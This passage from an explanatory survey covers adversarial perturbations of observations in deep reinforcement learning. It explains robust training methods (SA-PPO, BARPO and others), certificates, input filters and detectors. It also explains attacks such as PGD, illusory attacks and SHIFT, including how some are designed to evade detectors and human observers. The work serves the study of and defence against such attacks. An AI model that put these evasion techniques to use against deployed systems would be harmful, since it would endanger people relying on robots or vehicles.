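Here a* is the action the agent prefers at the true observation s, B(s) is the set of observations within the budget, and c is a small positive constant. Suppose the agent prefers "up" in some state, but the worst perturbation gives "up" a Q-value of 0.96 and "down" 0.99. The term for this state is 0.03. Training lowers it by changing the weights until "up" has the highest Q-value at every permitted observation. Once its margin over every other action is at least c everywhere in B(s), the term stays at −c and has no further effect.

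The regulariser can conflict with ordinary Q-learning. Two equally good actions have equal Q-values under the Bellman equation, but the regulariser pushes those values apart. A weight on the regulariser sets the balance between the two objectives. If the weight is too large, the agent could avoid the penalty by ignoring its observations.

PPO and DDPG agents need different versions of the penalty because their actions are continuous. For DDPG, the penalty is proportional to the largest distance a perturbation can move the action. For PPO, it is half the weighted squared change in the mean action, summed over the sampled states. The MAD attack maximises this same change, so it tests these agents on almost exactly what they trained for. Zhang and colleagues call the three methods SA-DQN, SA-DDPG and SA-PPO, after the SA-MDP.

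All three versions need the worst observation in B(s), which is hard to find exactly. One option is a gradient search with PGD, or with Langevin dynamics where the gradient at the true observation is zero. The search may miss the worst observation, which makes the penalty too small. The other option, convex relaxation, replaces the network's nonlinear units with simpler bounds and computes a value that the true maximum penalty can't exceed. Minimising this value pushes the true maximum down.

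The next table shows SA-DQN's scores at ε = 1/255. Each cell gives the natural reward followed by the reward under ten-step PGD.

| Game | Half the frames attacked in training | SA-DQN, gradient search | SA-DQN, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 25 / 0 | 34 / 24 | 30 / 30 |
| BankHeist | 1,126 / 9 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 |
| RoadRunner | 22,944 / 14 | 34,032 / 20,402 | 44,638 / 44,732 |

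The agents trained with convex relaxation lost almost no reward under this attack, and 50 steps of PGD did no more damage than 10. The training slightly lowered natural reward (the reward without an attack) on Freeway, to 30 compared with 34 for a vanilla agent.

In the PPO results in the following table, agents trained to resist attacks do much better, but the attacks still do a lot of damage. The second number in each cell is the reward under the most harmful of five attacks (random noise, critic, MAD, Robust Sarsa, and Robust Sarsa combined with MAD).

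| Task | ε | Vanilla PPO | Half the steps attacked in training | SA-PPO, gradient search | SA-PPO, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

The hopper kept about 1,400 points under attack, nearly twice as many as the vanilla agent but well under half of its own natural reward. The humanoid kept more than 90% of its return with the gradient search, and its natural reward was higher than the vanilla agent's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the regulariser can help in tasks with many inputs even without an attack. They trained at least 15 agents per method and task, and the SA-PPO agents generally kept more reward under attack, so the improvement doesn't depend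 on one lucky run.

SA-DDPG also helped in all five tasks tested. Under attack, an inverted pendulum agent trained without protection scored 92 of its usual 1,000 points. With SA-DDPG, it scored the full 1,000 when trained with convex relaxation and 423 when trained with the gradient search.

### What a certificate guarantees

A test shows only that particular attacks failed. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the agent's action at a given observation, whatever method the attacker uses. For a DQN agent, this means proving that

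$$\min_{\hat s\in B(s)} \big[Q(\hat s,a^*)-Q(\hat s,a)\big] > 0 \quad\text{for every other action } a$$

The simplest way to prove this is to work out the range of values each unit in the network can take. Suppose the inputs are x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and each can change by up to 0.1. A unit that computes 2x₁ − x₂ then lies between 0.5 and 1.1, and a unit that computes 2x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The calculation continues layer by layer up to the Q-values.

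These ranges contain every value the units can take, but they can be too wide. Suppose the two units are the Q-values, and the agent prefers the action with value 2x₁. Its true lead over the other action is x₂, which is never below 0.1, so no perturbation can change the agent's choice. But the separate ranges overlap and seem to allow the preferred action to fall 0.3 behind, so the calculation cannot certify the action even though it is safe. More refined relaxations track some of the links between units and lose less precision.

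Zhang and colleagues measured the share of actions in their test episodes that had a certificate at ε = 1/255. For the SA-DQN agents trained with convex relaxation, it was 100% on Pong and Freeway, 98.4% on BankHeist and 47.5% on RoadRunner. For the agents trained with PGD, it was zero in all four games. The PGD-trained Pong agent still kept its perfect score under attack, so a missing certificate does not mean that an attack would succeed.

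If every action in an episode has a certificate, an attack can't change the return either. The first action stays the same, so the environment moves to the same next state as it would without an attack, and the same holds at every later step. This argument fails if even one action lacks a certificate. At a certification rate of 98.4%, an episode of 1,000 steps has about 16 such actions. If an attacker changes one of them, the agent may reach states that the original calculation didn't cover. Zhang and colleagues concluded that, for most tasks, the environment is too complex to allow a certified reward comparable to a classifier's certified accuracy.

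A certificate also doesn't show that the action is good, and it holds only for the stated norm and budget. It is weaker still for continuous actions, because the action can still change and the certificate only limits by how much. These limits were a few times smaller for SA-DDPG agents than for agents without the regulariser.

### Why there may be no best policy

The earlier three-state example shows why there may be no policy that is best from every state under attack. The agent should move in S1 and stay in S2 and S3, but the attacker can show it any state in place of the true one.

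For every deterministic policy, there is a starting state from which choosing between staying and moving with equal probability does better. Six of the eight deterministic policies stay at some observations and move at others. These earn nothing, because the attacker can always show an observation that triggers the wrong action. The other two, always staying and always moving, do worse than random choice from S1.

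Always staying does better than random choice from S2 and S3, so random choice isn't best from every state either. To match that, a policy must always stay when it sees S2 or S3. It must also always stay when it sees S1, because the attacker can show S1 while the agent is in S2 or S3. But then the agent never leaves S1 when it starts there and earns nothing, which is worse than random choice, so no policy can be best from all three states.

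The example depends on an attacker powerful enough to make a state look like another that requires a different action. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* builds on a proof by Haoran Li and colleagues about a weaker attacker, who cannot make a state look like one with a different best action. They proved that a single policy is then best from every state, both under the strongest permitted attack and without an attack. In principle, an agent could therefore be robust without giving up any return.

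This condition is plausible for most Atari screens when each pixel changes by at most one brightness step. It is much less plausible for Reacher at ε = 1.5, where the attacker can often replace a reading with its average. Even when only small changes are allowed, the condition can fail near the point where the best action changes, although a mistake there usually loses little reward.

### Training for the worst case

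The regulariser limits how much the policy's behaviour changes, even when the change is harmless. Later methods take reward into account more directly. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, which introduced the attacker trained with PPO, also trained agents against such an attacker, alternating between training the two. RADIAL adds a penalty to the training loss based on provable bounds on the network's outputs, much like those used for certificates. WocaR trains the agent to estimate its worst-case return as well as its ordinary return, and penalises changes in the action probabilities as SA-PPO does.

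*On the Tension*, from December 2025, compares these methods on four MuJoCo tasks. It also proposes a new method, BARPO, and tests ARPO (adversarially robust policy optimization), which trains the agent to maximise its return under the strongest attacker. The table gives each agent's natural reward, followed by its lowest average return under six attacks, including the learned attacks SA-RL and PA-AD. For the established methods and BARPO, the table shows the median agent from 17 training runs.

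| Training method | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| ARPO | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
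| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

ARPO agents earned 32% to 72% less natural reward than the vanilla agents. This loss does not seem necessary for robustness, since SA-PPO and BARPO agents had much higher natural rewards than ARPO agents and usually kept more reward under the most harmful attack (SA-PPO in three of the four tasks, BARPO in all four). ARPO is the method that directly aims for a high return under attack, but it evidently failed to find the best policies for that objective.

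Comparing agents by the percentage of return they lose would hide this failure. Under the most harmful attack, the ARPO ant lost only about 3% of its natural reward and the BARPO ant lost about 44%, but the BARPO ant still earned far more.

*On the Tension* attributes ARPO's failure to the way these algorithms search for a policy. They improve it in small steps, each of which should raise the expected return. For example, a cautious policy might have a return of 1,400 under the strongest attack and a better one 3,200, while the fragile policies between them get almost nothing under attack. An algorithm that considers only the return under attack can't get from the first to the second, because every small step toward the second lowers that return. Without the attacker, the policies in between might get 2,000 or 3,000, so the algorithm could move through them to the better policy.

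The paper shows this effect in a toy problem with two states and two actions, where about a third of the starting policies led to a poor solution. The evidence is less direct for the MuJoCo tasks, because nobody can map all the policies a large network could represent.

BARPO avoids some of these traps by training against a weaker attacker, which looks for the largest change in the action probabilities instead of the lowest return. It also mixes in ordinary training without an attack. Adding the ordinary training raised the walker's return without an attack from about 4,270 to 4,732, but lowered its return under the most harmful attack from about 3,470 to 2,699. The two approximate figures are calculated from percentages in the paper.

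BARPO has the best result under attack in every task, but its developers ran these tests, and its lead is small on the hopper. Returns also vary a lot between episodes, with a standard deviation of about 1,200 for the walker under PA-AD. The conflict between natural and attack reward is weaker than ARPO alone would suggest, since SA-PPO and BARPO both had a higher natural reward than vanilla PPO on the hopper and the walker.

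### Unfamiliar attacks and other budgets

An agent can do well against the attacks its designers had in mind and still fail against a new one. *On the Tension* reports that the SA-PPO walker earned a reward of 4,833 under MAD, almost as much as without an attack. It earned 2,775 under Robust Sarsa and only 997 under PA-AD, which didn't exist when Zhang and colleagues designed SA-PPO. The WocaR walker also fell from 3,358 under Robust Sarsa to 1,064 under PA-AD. SA-RL is sometimes the stronger attack, so a fair test needs both it and PA-AD. The RADIAL ant, for example, earned 2,364 under SA-RL and 3,261 under PA-AD.

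Protection against larger perturbations is just as uncertain. SA-DQN's regulariser covers only observations within the training budget ε, and it stops having an effect once the preferred action has a small lead at all of them. An agent could therefore be safe up to ε and vulnerable just beyond it. The RADIAL-DQN agent described earlier was trained with a different loss, but it collapsed on RoadRunner when the budget tripled, while the RADIAL-A3C agent did not.

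Schott and colleagues tested adversarial training on HalfCheetah. They took an agent that had already learned to run using SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm for continuous actions that uses a critic to improve a stochastic policy, and continued its training under a one-step gradient attack of fixed size, measured in the ℓ2 norm. Each resulting agent became robust to attacks of the size it had trained on, but did poorly when the perturbations were much smaller or much larger.

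Kos and Song, by contrast, found that resistance carried over to perturbations of other magnitudes. The two experiments used different tasks, algorithms and norms, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. The HalfCheetah agent may have learned to compensate for a perturbation of a particular size, which would cause errors when the real perturbation was smaller.

Drawing a random size for each attack during training gave protection over a wider range. Schott and colleagues got better results by adjusting the size to the situation, so that the task always stayed solvable. They require that an attack leave at least a fraction α of the return at stake within reach:

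$$Q_{\text{attack}} \ge Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,\big(Q_{\text{clean}} - Q_{\text{worst}}\big)$$

The three Q values are the returns that the best possible agent could still earn after a given action under the chosen attack, under the worst attack allowed, and without an attack. If an action is worth 1,000 points without an attack and 200 under the worst one, α = 0.6 means that the chosen attack must leave at least 680 points achievable. This permits only small perturbations on the narrow bridge but large ones in open terrain, where the agent can recover from errors.

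The best possible agent is unknown, so a slowly updated copy of the current agent takes its place. A network estimates the return this copy would earn from each state at each attack size. The attacker checks 40 sizes, from 0.3 downward, and finds the largest that satisfies the condition. It then draws the actual size from a distribution based on this value, with an upper limit of 0.5, so the agent occasionally faces a harder attack than the condition allows.

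Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 did well at all attack sizes, and 0.6 worked best. The agent trained with 0.6 got more reward than the agents trained with random attack sizes, both without an attack and at every attack size tested. The main comparison covers one task, with three training runs per method, and uses the same type of attack for training and testing. It supports adapting the attack to the situation, but gives little evidence about protection against learned attackers such as PA-AD.

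### Filtering the observation instead of retraining

Some defences leave the policy unchanged and process each observation before the policy receives it. *RoAd-RL*, the benchmark from June 2026, tests several of these on a simulated moon landing with eight inputs and a highway task with 25. Smoothing averages the last three observations, squeezing rounds each value to one of 16 levels, and another filter adds a little random noise. A detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one that seemed clean.

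The next table gives scores for attack budgets from 0 to 0.05. A score of 1 means the agent earned as much reward as it would with no attack and no defence.

| Agent and task | Attack | No defence | Smoothing | Noise | Squeezing | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, moon landing | FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.728 | 0.547 | −2.018 |
| SAC, moon landing | PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.556 | 0.346 | −0.634 |
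| DQN, highway | FGSM | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.933 | 0.979 |
| SAC, highway | FGSM | 1.002 | 0.541 | 1.001 | 0.987 | 0.153 |

Several filters did more harm than the attacks. On the moon landing, the detector turned positive returns into negative ones, probably because it kept replacing harmless observations with outdated ones. Smoothing worked well for only some agents, although the paper's abstract says that it "consistently achieves strong performance". It helped the SAC agent on the moon landing but cut the SAC agent's score almost in half on the highway, where the attack did no damage.

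The PPO agent on the highway scored exactly 1.000 with every attack and every filter. These scores could mean that the agent is perfectly robust, or only that it takes the same actions whatever it observes, as the "always stay" policy does in the three-state example.

These tests probably overstate the benefit of the filters that seem to help. The attacks in *RoAd-RL* compute their gradients from the policy alone and ignore the filter. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could include it in the calculation and choose perturbations that still work after averaging. The benchmark also doesn't yet include adversarial training or certified methods, so it can't show whether a filter would further protect an agent trained to resist attacks with a method such as SA-PPO or BARPO.

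## Whether a real attacker could do this

To run the attack loop, an attacker must be able to change every observation after the sensor produces it and before the network receives it. In a simulation, this takes a few lines of code. On a real machine, the attacker would need access to the data between the sensor and the network, a copy of the victim's network or a good substitute, and enough computing power to calculate each perturbation in time.

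### Access to the observation

Huang and colleagues don't describe how an attacker would get into a position to alter the agent's observations. Possible entry points are the camera's own software, the link between the camera and the computer, and the program that shrinks and rescales the image.

An attacker with that much access may not need small perturbations. They could replay old video or, with a little more access, control the motors directly. Tekgul and Marchal similarly point out that anyone who can rewrite the observations stored in the agent's memory can ruin its performance without computing an adversarial perturbation.

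The usual reply is that an attacker who has compromised one component, such as a camera, may not have access to others, such as the motors, and that crude tampering attracts attention. Tekgul and Marchal leave frame swapping out of their threat model because they consider it easy to detect. This reply works only if a person or a program is checking the observations. Otherwise, the attacker could simply blank the screen and would have no reason to stay within the budget ε.

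### Rounding

Storing the image in 8 bits erases any ℓ∞ perturbation with ε below half a brightness level, about 0.002. This includes the attack with ε = 0.001, which changes each pixel by at most about a quarter of a level, and all the attacks in the earlier comparison of PA-AD with other attacks on vanilla Atari agents, where ε ranged from 0.0002 to 0.001. These attacks can only work if they change the image after the software has converted the brightness levels to decimals.

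An attacker who can write only whole brightness levels may still be able to change the agent's input by less than one level. The original screen has 33,600 pixels and the reduced one has 7,056, so each reduced pixel combines about five originals. If the software averages them and keeps the fraction, raising one of the five by a single level changes the result by about 0.0008. This method fails if the software rounds after shrinking the image.

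Rounding to whole pixel levels doesn't remove perturbations of at least half a level, and it can enlarge them. An ε of 0.003 is about three quarters of a level, so rounding moves each changed pixel by a full level. At an ε of one level (1/255), Zhang and colleagues' ten-step PGD attack still made vanilla agents lose every point on Pong and score nothing on Freeway. Rounding therefore rules out the smallest perturbation budgets but doesn't protect an ordinary agent.

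### Frames already in memory

FGSM changes all four frames of an Atari stack, including the three already in the agent's memory. Tekgul and Marchal let their attacker read this memory but not write to it, which rules out FGSM in its usual form.

The attacker can comply by changing only the newest frame, o_t, and leaving the older ones as the agent stored them:

$$\big(\tilde o_{t-3},\;\tilde o_{t-2},\;\tilde o_{t-1},\;\; o_t+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{o_t}J)\big)$$

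The tildes mark frames that the attacker perturbed when they arrived. If the four frames have equally large gradients, the new perturbation has a quarter of the effect of perturbing the whole stack. The older perturbations may add to this effect, but the attacker chose them to change earlier actions. Hussenot and colleagues perturbed only the newest frame and still reduced agents to random play with a budget of a fifth of a brightness level. Rounding would erase a change that small, so an attacker who faces both restrictions needs a larger budget.

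Universal perturbations can avoid the memory problem because the attacker prepares them in advance. In the standard DQN arrangement, however, successive stacks overlap, so each frame moves through all four positions. UAP-S uses a different pattern for each position, so the pattern on a frame would have to change after the frame had been delivered. UAP-O avoids this difficulty because it uses the same pattern in every position.

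Zhang and colleagues trained their Atari agents on single frames, so the memory objection doesn't apply to their results. The rounding objection doesn't apply to their PGD attack at 1/255 either.

### Time

The attacker also has to finish computing the perturbation before the agent acts. FGSM is easily fast enough for this on Pong. In Tekgul and Marchal's MuJoCo tests, it took about 0.3 milliseconds, and the attacker had just under 8 milliseconds.

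Attacks that take several gradient steps have less time to spare. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that designed PA-AD, report in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that PGD and similar attacks take about 20 milliseconds with ten iterations. That is longer than the gap between two screen frames, but an Atari agent makes only 15 decisions a second, or one every 67 milliseconds, so the attack can keep pace if the agent tolerates a short delay in receiving its input.

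Tekgul and Marchal argue that iterative attacks are unrealistic because they must query the agent repeatedly and reset the environment. This is true of some black-box methods, but a white-box attacker can run PGD on a copy of the network without querying the real agent or resetting its environment. The reported attack times come from workstations with powerful graphics processors, and a small device hidden in a robot would probably be slower.

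### Detectors

Games and robots follow rules, so a defender can check whether each new observation fits what came before. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, built a detector on this idea. At each step:

1. A second network predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions.
2. The policy computes its action probabilities for the predicted frame and for the frame that actually arrived.
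3. The detector adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the total exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm.
4. After an alarm, the agent acts on the predicted frame instead of the real one.

They trained the prediction network on a million frames from each of five Atari games. In their tests, the attacker perturbed a random half of the timesteps with ε = 0.003, using FGSM, a multi-step version of it, or Carlini and Wagner's method. The detector compared favourably with three detectors designed for single images. A detection counted as correct only if the perturbation had changed the action, a stricter test than counting every perturbation.

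The attacker in these tests didn't know about the detector. The prediction network uses earlier frames that may also be perturbed. Lin and colleagues argued that this does little harm, because the attacker designed those perturbations to fool the policy, not the prediction network.

Tekgul and Marchal rebuilt the detector and found that this reasoning doesn't hold for every attack. The table shows average returns for DQN agents at ε = 0.01. The OSFW attack computes one pattern from the first states of each episode.

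| Attack | Pong, no detector | Pong, with detector | Freeway, no detector | Freeway, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −21.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 32.6 |
| UAP-S | −21.0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 22.9 |
| UAP-O | −19.8 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 25.8 |
| OSFW | −20.0 | −19.7 | 2.0 | 24.1 |
| OSFW(U) | −21.0 | −21.0 | 0.5 | 20.9 |

On Pong, the detector restored the agent's full score under FGSM but was useless against both versions of OSFW. This is probably because a fixed pattern appears in all the earlier frames, so the prediction network reproduces it. The predicted and real frames then mislead the policy in the same way, and the detector finds no difference.

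Tekgul and Marchal's own detector, AD³, uses the agent's actions rather than the images. During safe play, it learns how often one action follows another. In use, it raises an alarm if the current episode's pattern stays too far from the learned one. It detected all five attacks on Pong without a false alarm. On Freeway, it was perfect in 12 of 15 combinations of attack and training algorithm. It did worse on Breakout, where attacked games often ended before it had recorded enough actions.

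On Pong, AD³ waits 400 steps before it starts checking for an attack, which is about 27 seconds at 15 decisions per second. This delay would matter more outside a game, since a car could crash long before then. Tekgul and Marchal note that an attacker could avoid detection by perturbing fewer steps, though they expect this to reduce the damage.

False alarms are a further problem if attacks are rare. Suppose one episode in 1,000 is under attack, and a detector catches every attack but also flags 3% of normal episodes. It then raises about 30 false alarms for each real one. The agent's response to an alarm therefore matters, because stopping a car on a motorway may be dangerous in itself, while stopping a Pong game does little harm.

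### Attacks that look consistent over time

A more careful attacker can take the detector into account. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, limit how unusual the whole sequence of observations and actions looks, instead of relying only on the size of each perturbation. Their attacker minimises the victim's return subject to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{normal}}\,\|\,p_{\text{attacked}}\big)\le K$$

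Here p_normal and p_attacked are the probability distributions of these sequences without and with the attack. K limits how detectable the attack may be. The paper's symbol for this limit is ε, but this ε is not the perturbation budget. If K is 0, the two distributions are identical, and no detector that uses only observations and actions can do better than guessing.

The paper's simplest example has two starting states, A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. The agent has to recognise the state to choose the right action. An ordinary attacker always shows the wrong state, which reduces the agent's expected return from 1 to 0. But the agent now sees A two thirds of the time instead of one third, so it can detect the attack after enough episodes. The undetectable attacker always shows B when the state is A, but shows A only half the time when the state is B. The agent then sees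 A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack. Its expected return is 1/6, so the attacker does less damage by staying hidden.

For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues made perfectly consistent attacks by choosing a false starting observation and simulating what would follow from it, given the agent's actions. The agent therefore sees a believable episode that isn't the real one. They also trained attackers by reinforcement learning, with a penalty that grows when the sequence of observations becomes too unusual.

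Franzmeyer and colleagues tested older attacks and trained illusory attacks on CartPole, Pendulum, Hopper and HalfCheetah, using an existing detector tuned to give false alarms 3% of the time. It caught nearly all the older attacks but very few of the trained illusory ones. Without a detector, the older attacks did more damage. When the researchers counted every detected episode as harmless, the trained illusory attacks did the most damage on average.

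In one study, ten people watched videos of CartPole and Pendulum. They readily noticed the older attacks but called the videos of illusory attacks suspicious about as often as the normal ones. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The attacker needs to know how the environment moves from one state to the next. The observations had at most 17 numbers, and Sun and colleagues write that the method does not scale to images. The attack can also fail if the defender has a second, trustworthy sensor. The false observations are consistent with each other but don't match the real state of the environment, so one accurate reading may be enough to reveal the attack.

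### Changes that alter the meaning of an image

Sun and colleagues object to the norm limit because a small ℓ∞ perturbation seldom changes what an image shows. In their driving example, a PGD attack with ε = 15/255 covers the picture in visible noise, but the pedestrians are still visible on the crossing. A defence that removes the noise can recover the scene. The objection applies less to the ℓ1 attack of Huang and colleagues, which drew a false ball on the Pong screen.

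Their attack, SHIFT, replaces the observation with a new image. It uses a diffusion model, a network that makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. They train the model on normal play to generate the next frame from the previous four frames and actions. This training does not involve the victim, so one model can serve against many agents in the same environment. During the attack, the image ŝ also moves at each step in a direction that makes the victim's response worse:

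$$\hat s \leftarrow \hat s-\Gamma\,\nabla_{\hat s}\,Q\big(s,\pi(\hat s)\big)$$

Γ sets the strength of this push. Q evaluates the action in the true state s, as in Zhang and colleagues' corrected critic attack. Another network, an autoencoder trained on normal frames, then makes the image more realistic.

One version of the attack, SHIFT-O, generates each false frame from the true history, so it may remove a pedestrian and leave the rest of the street unchanged. The other, SHIFT-I, works from the false frames the agent has already seen, so it can build up an imaginary drive in which the car has already passed the crossing.

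The next table shows average rewards over ten runs with an attack at every step. Each cell gives the reward under SHIFT-O, then under SHIFT-I. SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN are agents trained to resist norm-limited perturbations. DP-DQN and DMBP use diffusion models to clean the observation. AirSim is a driving simulator.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no attack | 21.0 | 34.1 | 40.3 |
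| DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 1.2 / 12.2 | 9.8 / 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 20.2 / 20.2 | 5.2 / 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 / −21.0 | 10.2 / 15.0 | 0.9 / 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 / −21.0 | 21.8 / 10.6 | 18.8 / 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 / −20.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

On Pong, norm-based training gave practically no protection. SA-DQN had kept a perfect score there under PGD at 1/255, but its training and certificates cover only observations within that budget, which SHIFT exceeds. On Freeway, SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN kept more than half of the normal score. CAR-DQN kept less than half, but all three did better than the vanilla agent under both versions of SHIFT. Sun and colleagues' claim that SHIFT cuts rewards by more than 50% and breaks all known defences overstates several of the Freeway results.

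Older attacks were much weaker than SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I against DP-DQN on Freeway. The agent scored 29.0 under both PGD and PA-AD with ε = 15/255, compared with 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I. SHIFT-I changed 51% of the agent's actions, while PGD changed about 3%.

The evidence that SHIFT is hard to detect is weaker. Its images scored as the most realistic, but the autoencoder that produced the score had also guided the attack. Two detectors that measure changes between successive frames missed both versions of SHIFT, but they also missed PGD at 1/255. A detector that Sun and colleagues trained on ordinary diffusion images flagged at least 95% of such images and less than 5% of SHIFT's. A detector trained on SHIFT's output might do better.

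SHIFT also requires the attacker to know the true state, the victim's policy and any defence. Generating each image takes about 0.2 seconds on a high-end graphics card. An Atari agent makes three decisions in that time, though Sun and colleagues call the attack feasible in real time. Attacking only a quarter of the steps doesn't fully solve this, because SHIFT-I must still generate false frames in between to keep its imaginary episode going. SHIFT-O can show the true frames in between, but the attack is then much weaker in some tasks. In the shooting game Doom, DMBP still earned a reward of 65 under this attack, compared with the vanilla agent's normal reward of about 75.

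### Robots, cars and physical objects

Sun and colleagues ran their driving experiments in simulators, as Fan and colleagues did with their attacks on cars and drones. In a second driving task, with a PPO agent and continuous actions, the reward fell from 23.3 to 2.7 under the MAD attack, 2.0 under SHIFT-O and 0.8 under SHIFT-I. When the agent had the DMBP defence, the gap between MAD and the two SHIFT attacks was much wider, with rewards of 16.8 under MAD, 4.4 under SHIFT-O and 2.5 under SHIFT-I.

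These agents learned from reward, and the attacks could change every observation. Agents that learn by imitating demonstrations can be vulnerable too. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, a fixed pattern made some simulated robot arms trained this way fail almost every time.

Lin and colleagues left tests on real robots for later work because perturbing every timestep is still difficult in the physical world. Huang and colleagues suggested a different method, such as adding paint to a road to confuse a car's lane-following policy. Franzmeyer and colleagues describe a line of research on such patches, which alter a physical object and don't require access to all of the sensor's pixels.

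A patch avoids most of the practical objections. The camera records it like any other object, so the attacker doesn't have to break into the software, rewrite stored frames or compute anything while the agent acts. Its colours can also be strong enough to survive rounding. But the attacker can't adapt the patch to each observation. The patch affects the agent only while it is in view, and it has to work at different distances, at different angles and in different light.

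The success of fixed patterns on Atari doesn't show whether a patch would work. Those patterns cover the whole screen and stay aligned with its pixels, whereas paint on a road looks larger and moves across the image as the car approaches. A transparent sticker on the lens would be a closer physical equivalent, but the attacker would need to reach the camera.

### A worst-case test without an attacker

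The threat model is also useful where nobody would attack. An agent that keeps its return under the strongest possible perturbation within ε also keeps it under any sensor error within ε, whether from noise, drift or poor calibration. Testing with random noise can't guarantee this, because it samples only a few of the possible errors.

The more inputs an agent has, the less likely a natural error is to resemble the worst case. Suppose poor calibration shifts each sensor's reading by a fixed amount, either +ε or −ε at random, and one combination of signs is the most harmful. With the inverted pendulum's four inputs, one machine in 16 would have that combination. With the walker's 17 inputs, it would be one in 131,072, and for an Atari screen the chance is practically zero. Failing the test is therefore a more realistic warning for a simple controller than for an agent that works from images.

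Real camera faults may also lie far outside the norm limit. Sun and colleagues tested simple image changes, proposed by Korkmaz, that do not depend on the victim's network. The table gives rewards on Pong, where each agent scores 21 without an attack.

| Change to the image | DQN | SA-DQN | DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 |
| Rotation by one degree | −20 | −18 | 14.6 |
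| Slight shift | −21 | −21 | 17.8 |

A loose mount could rotate a camera by one degree, and dirt could blur its image. SA-DQN resists any perturbation of one brightness level on this game, but it lost almost every point after three of these four changes. A developer worried about sensor faults would need to test those faults as well as small worst-case perturbations.
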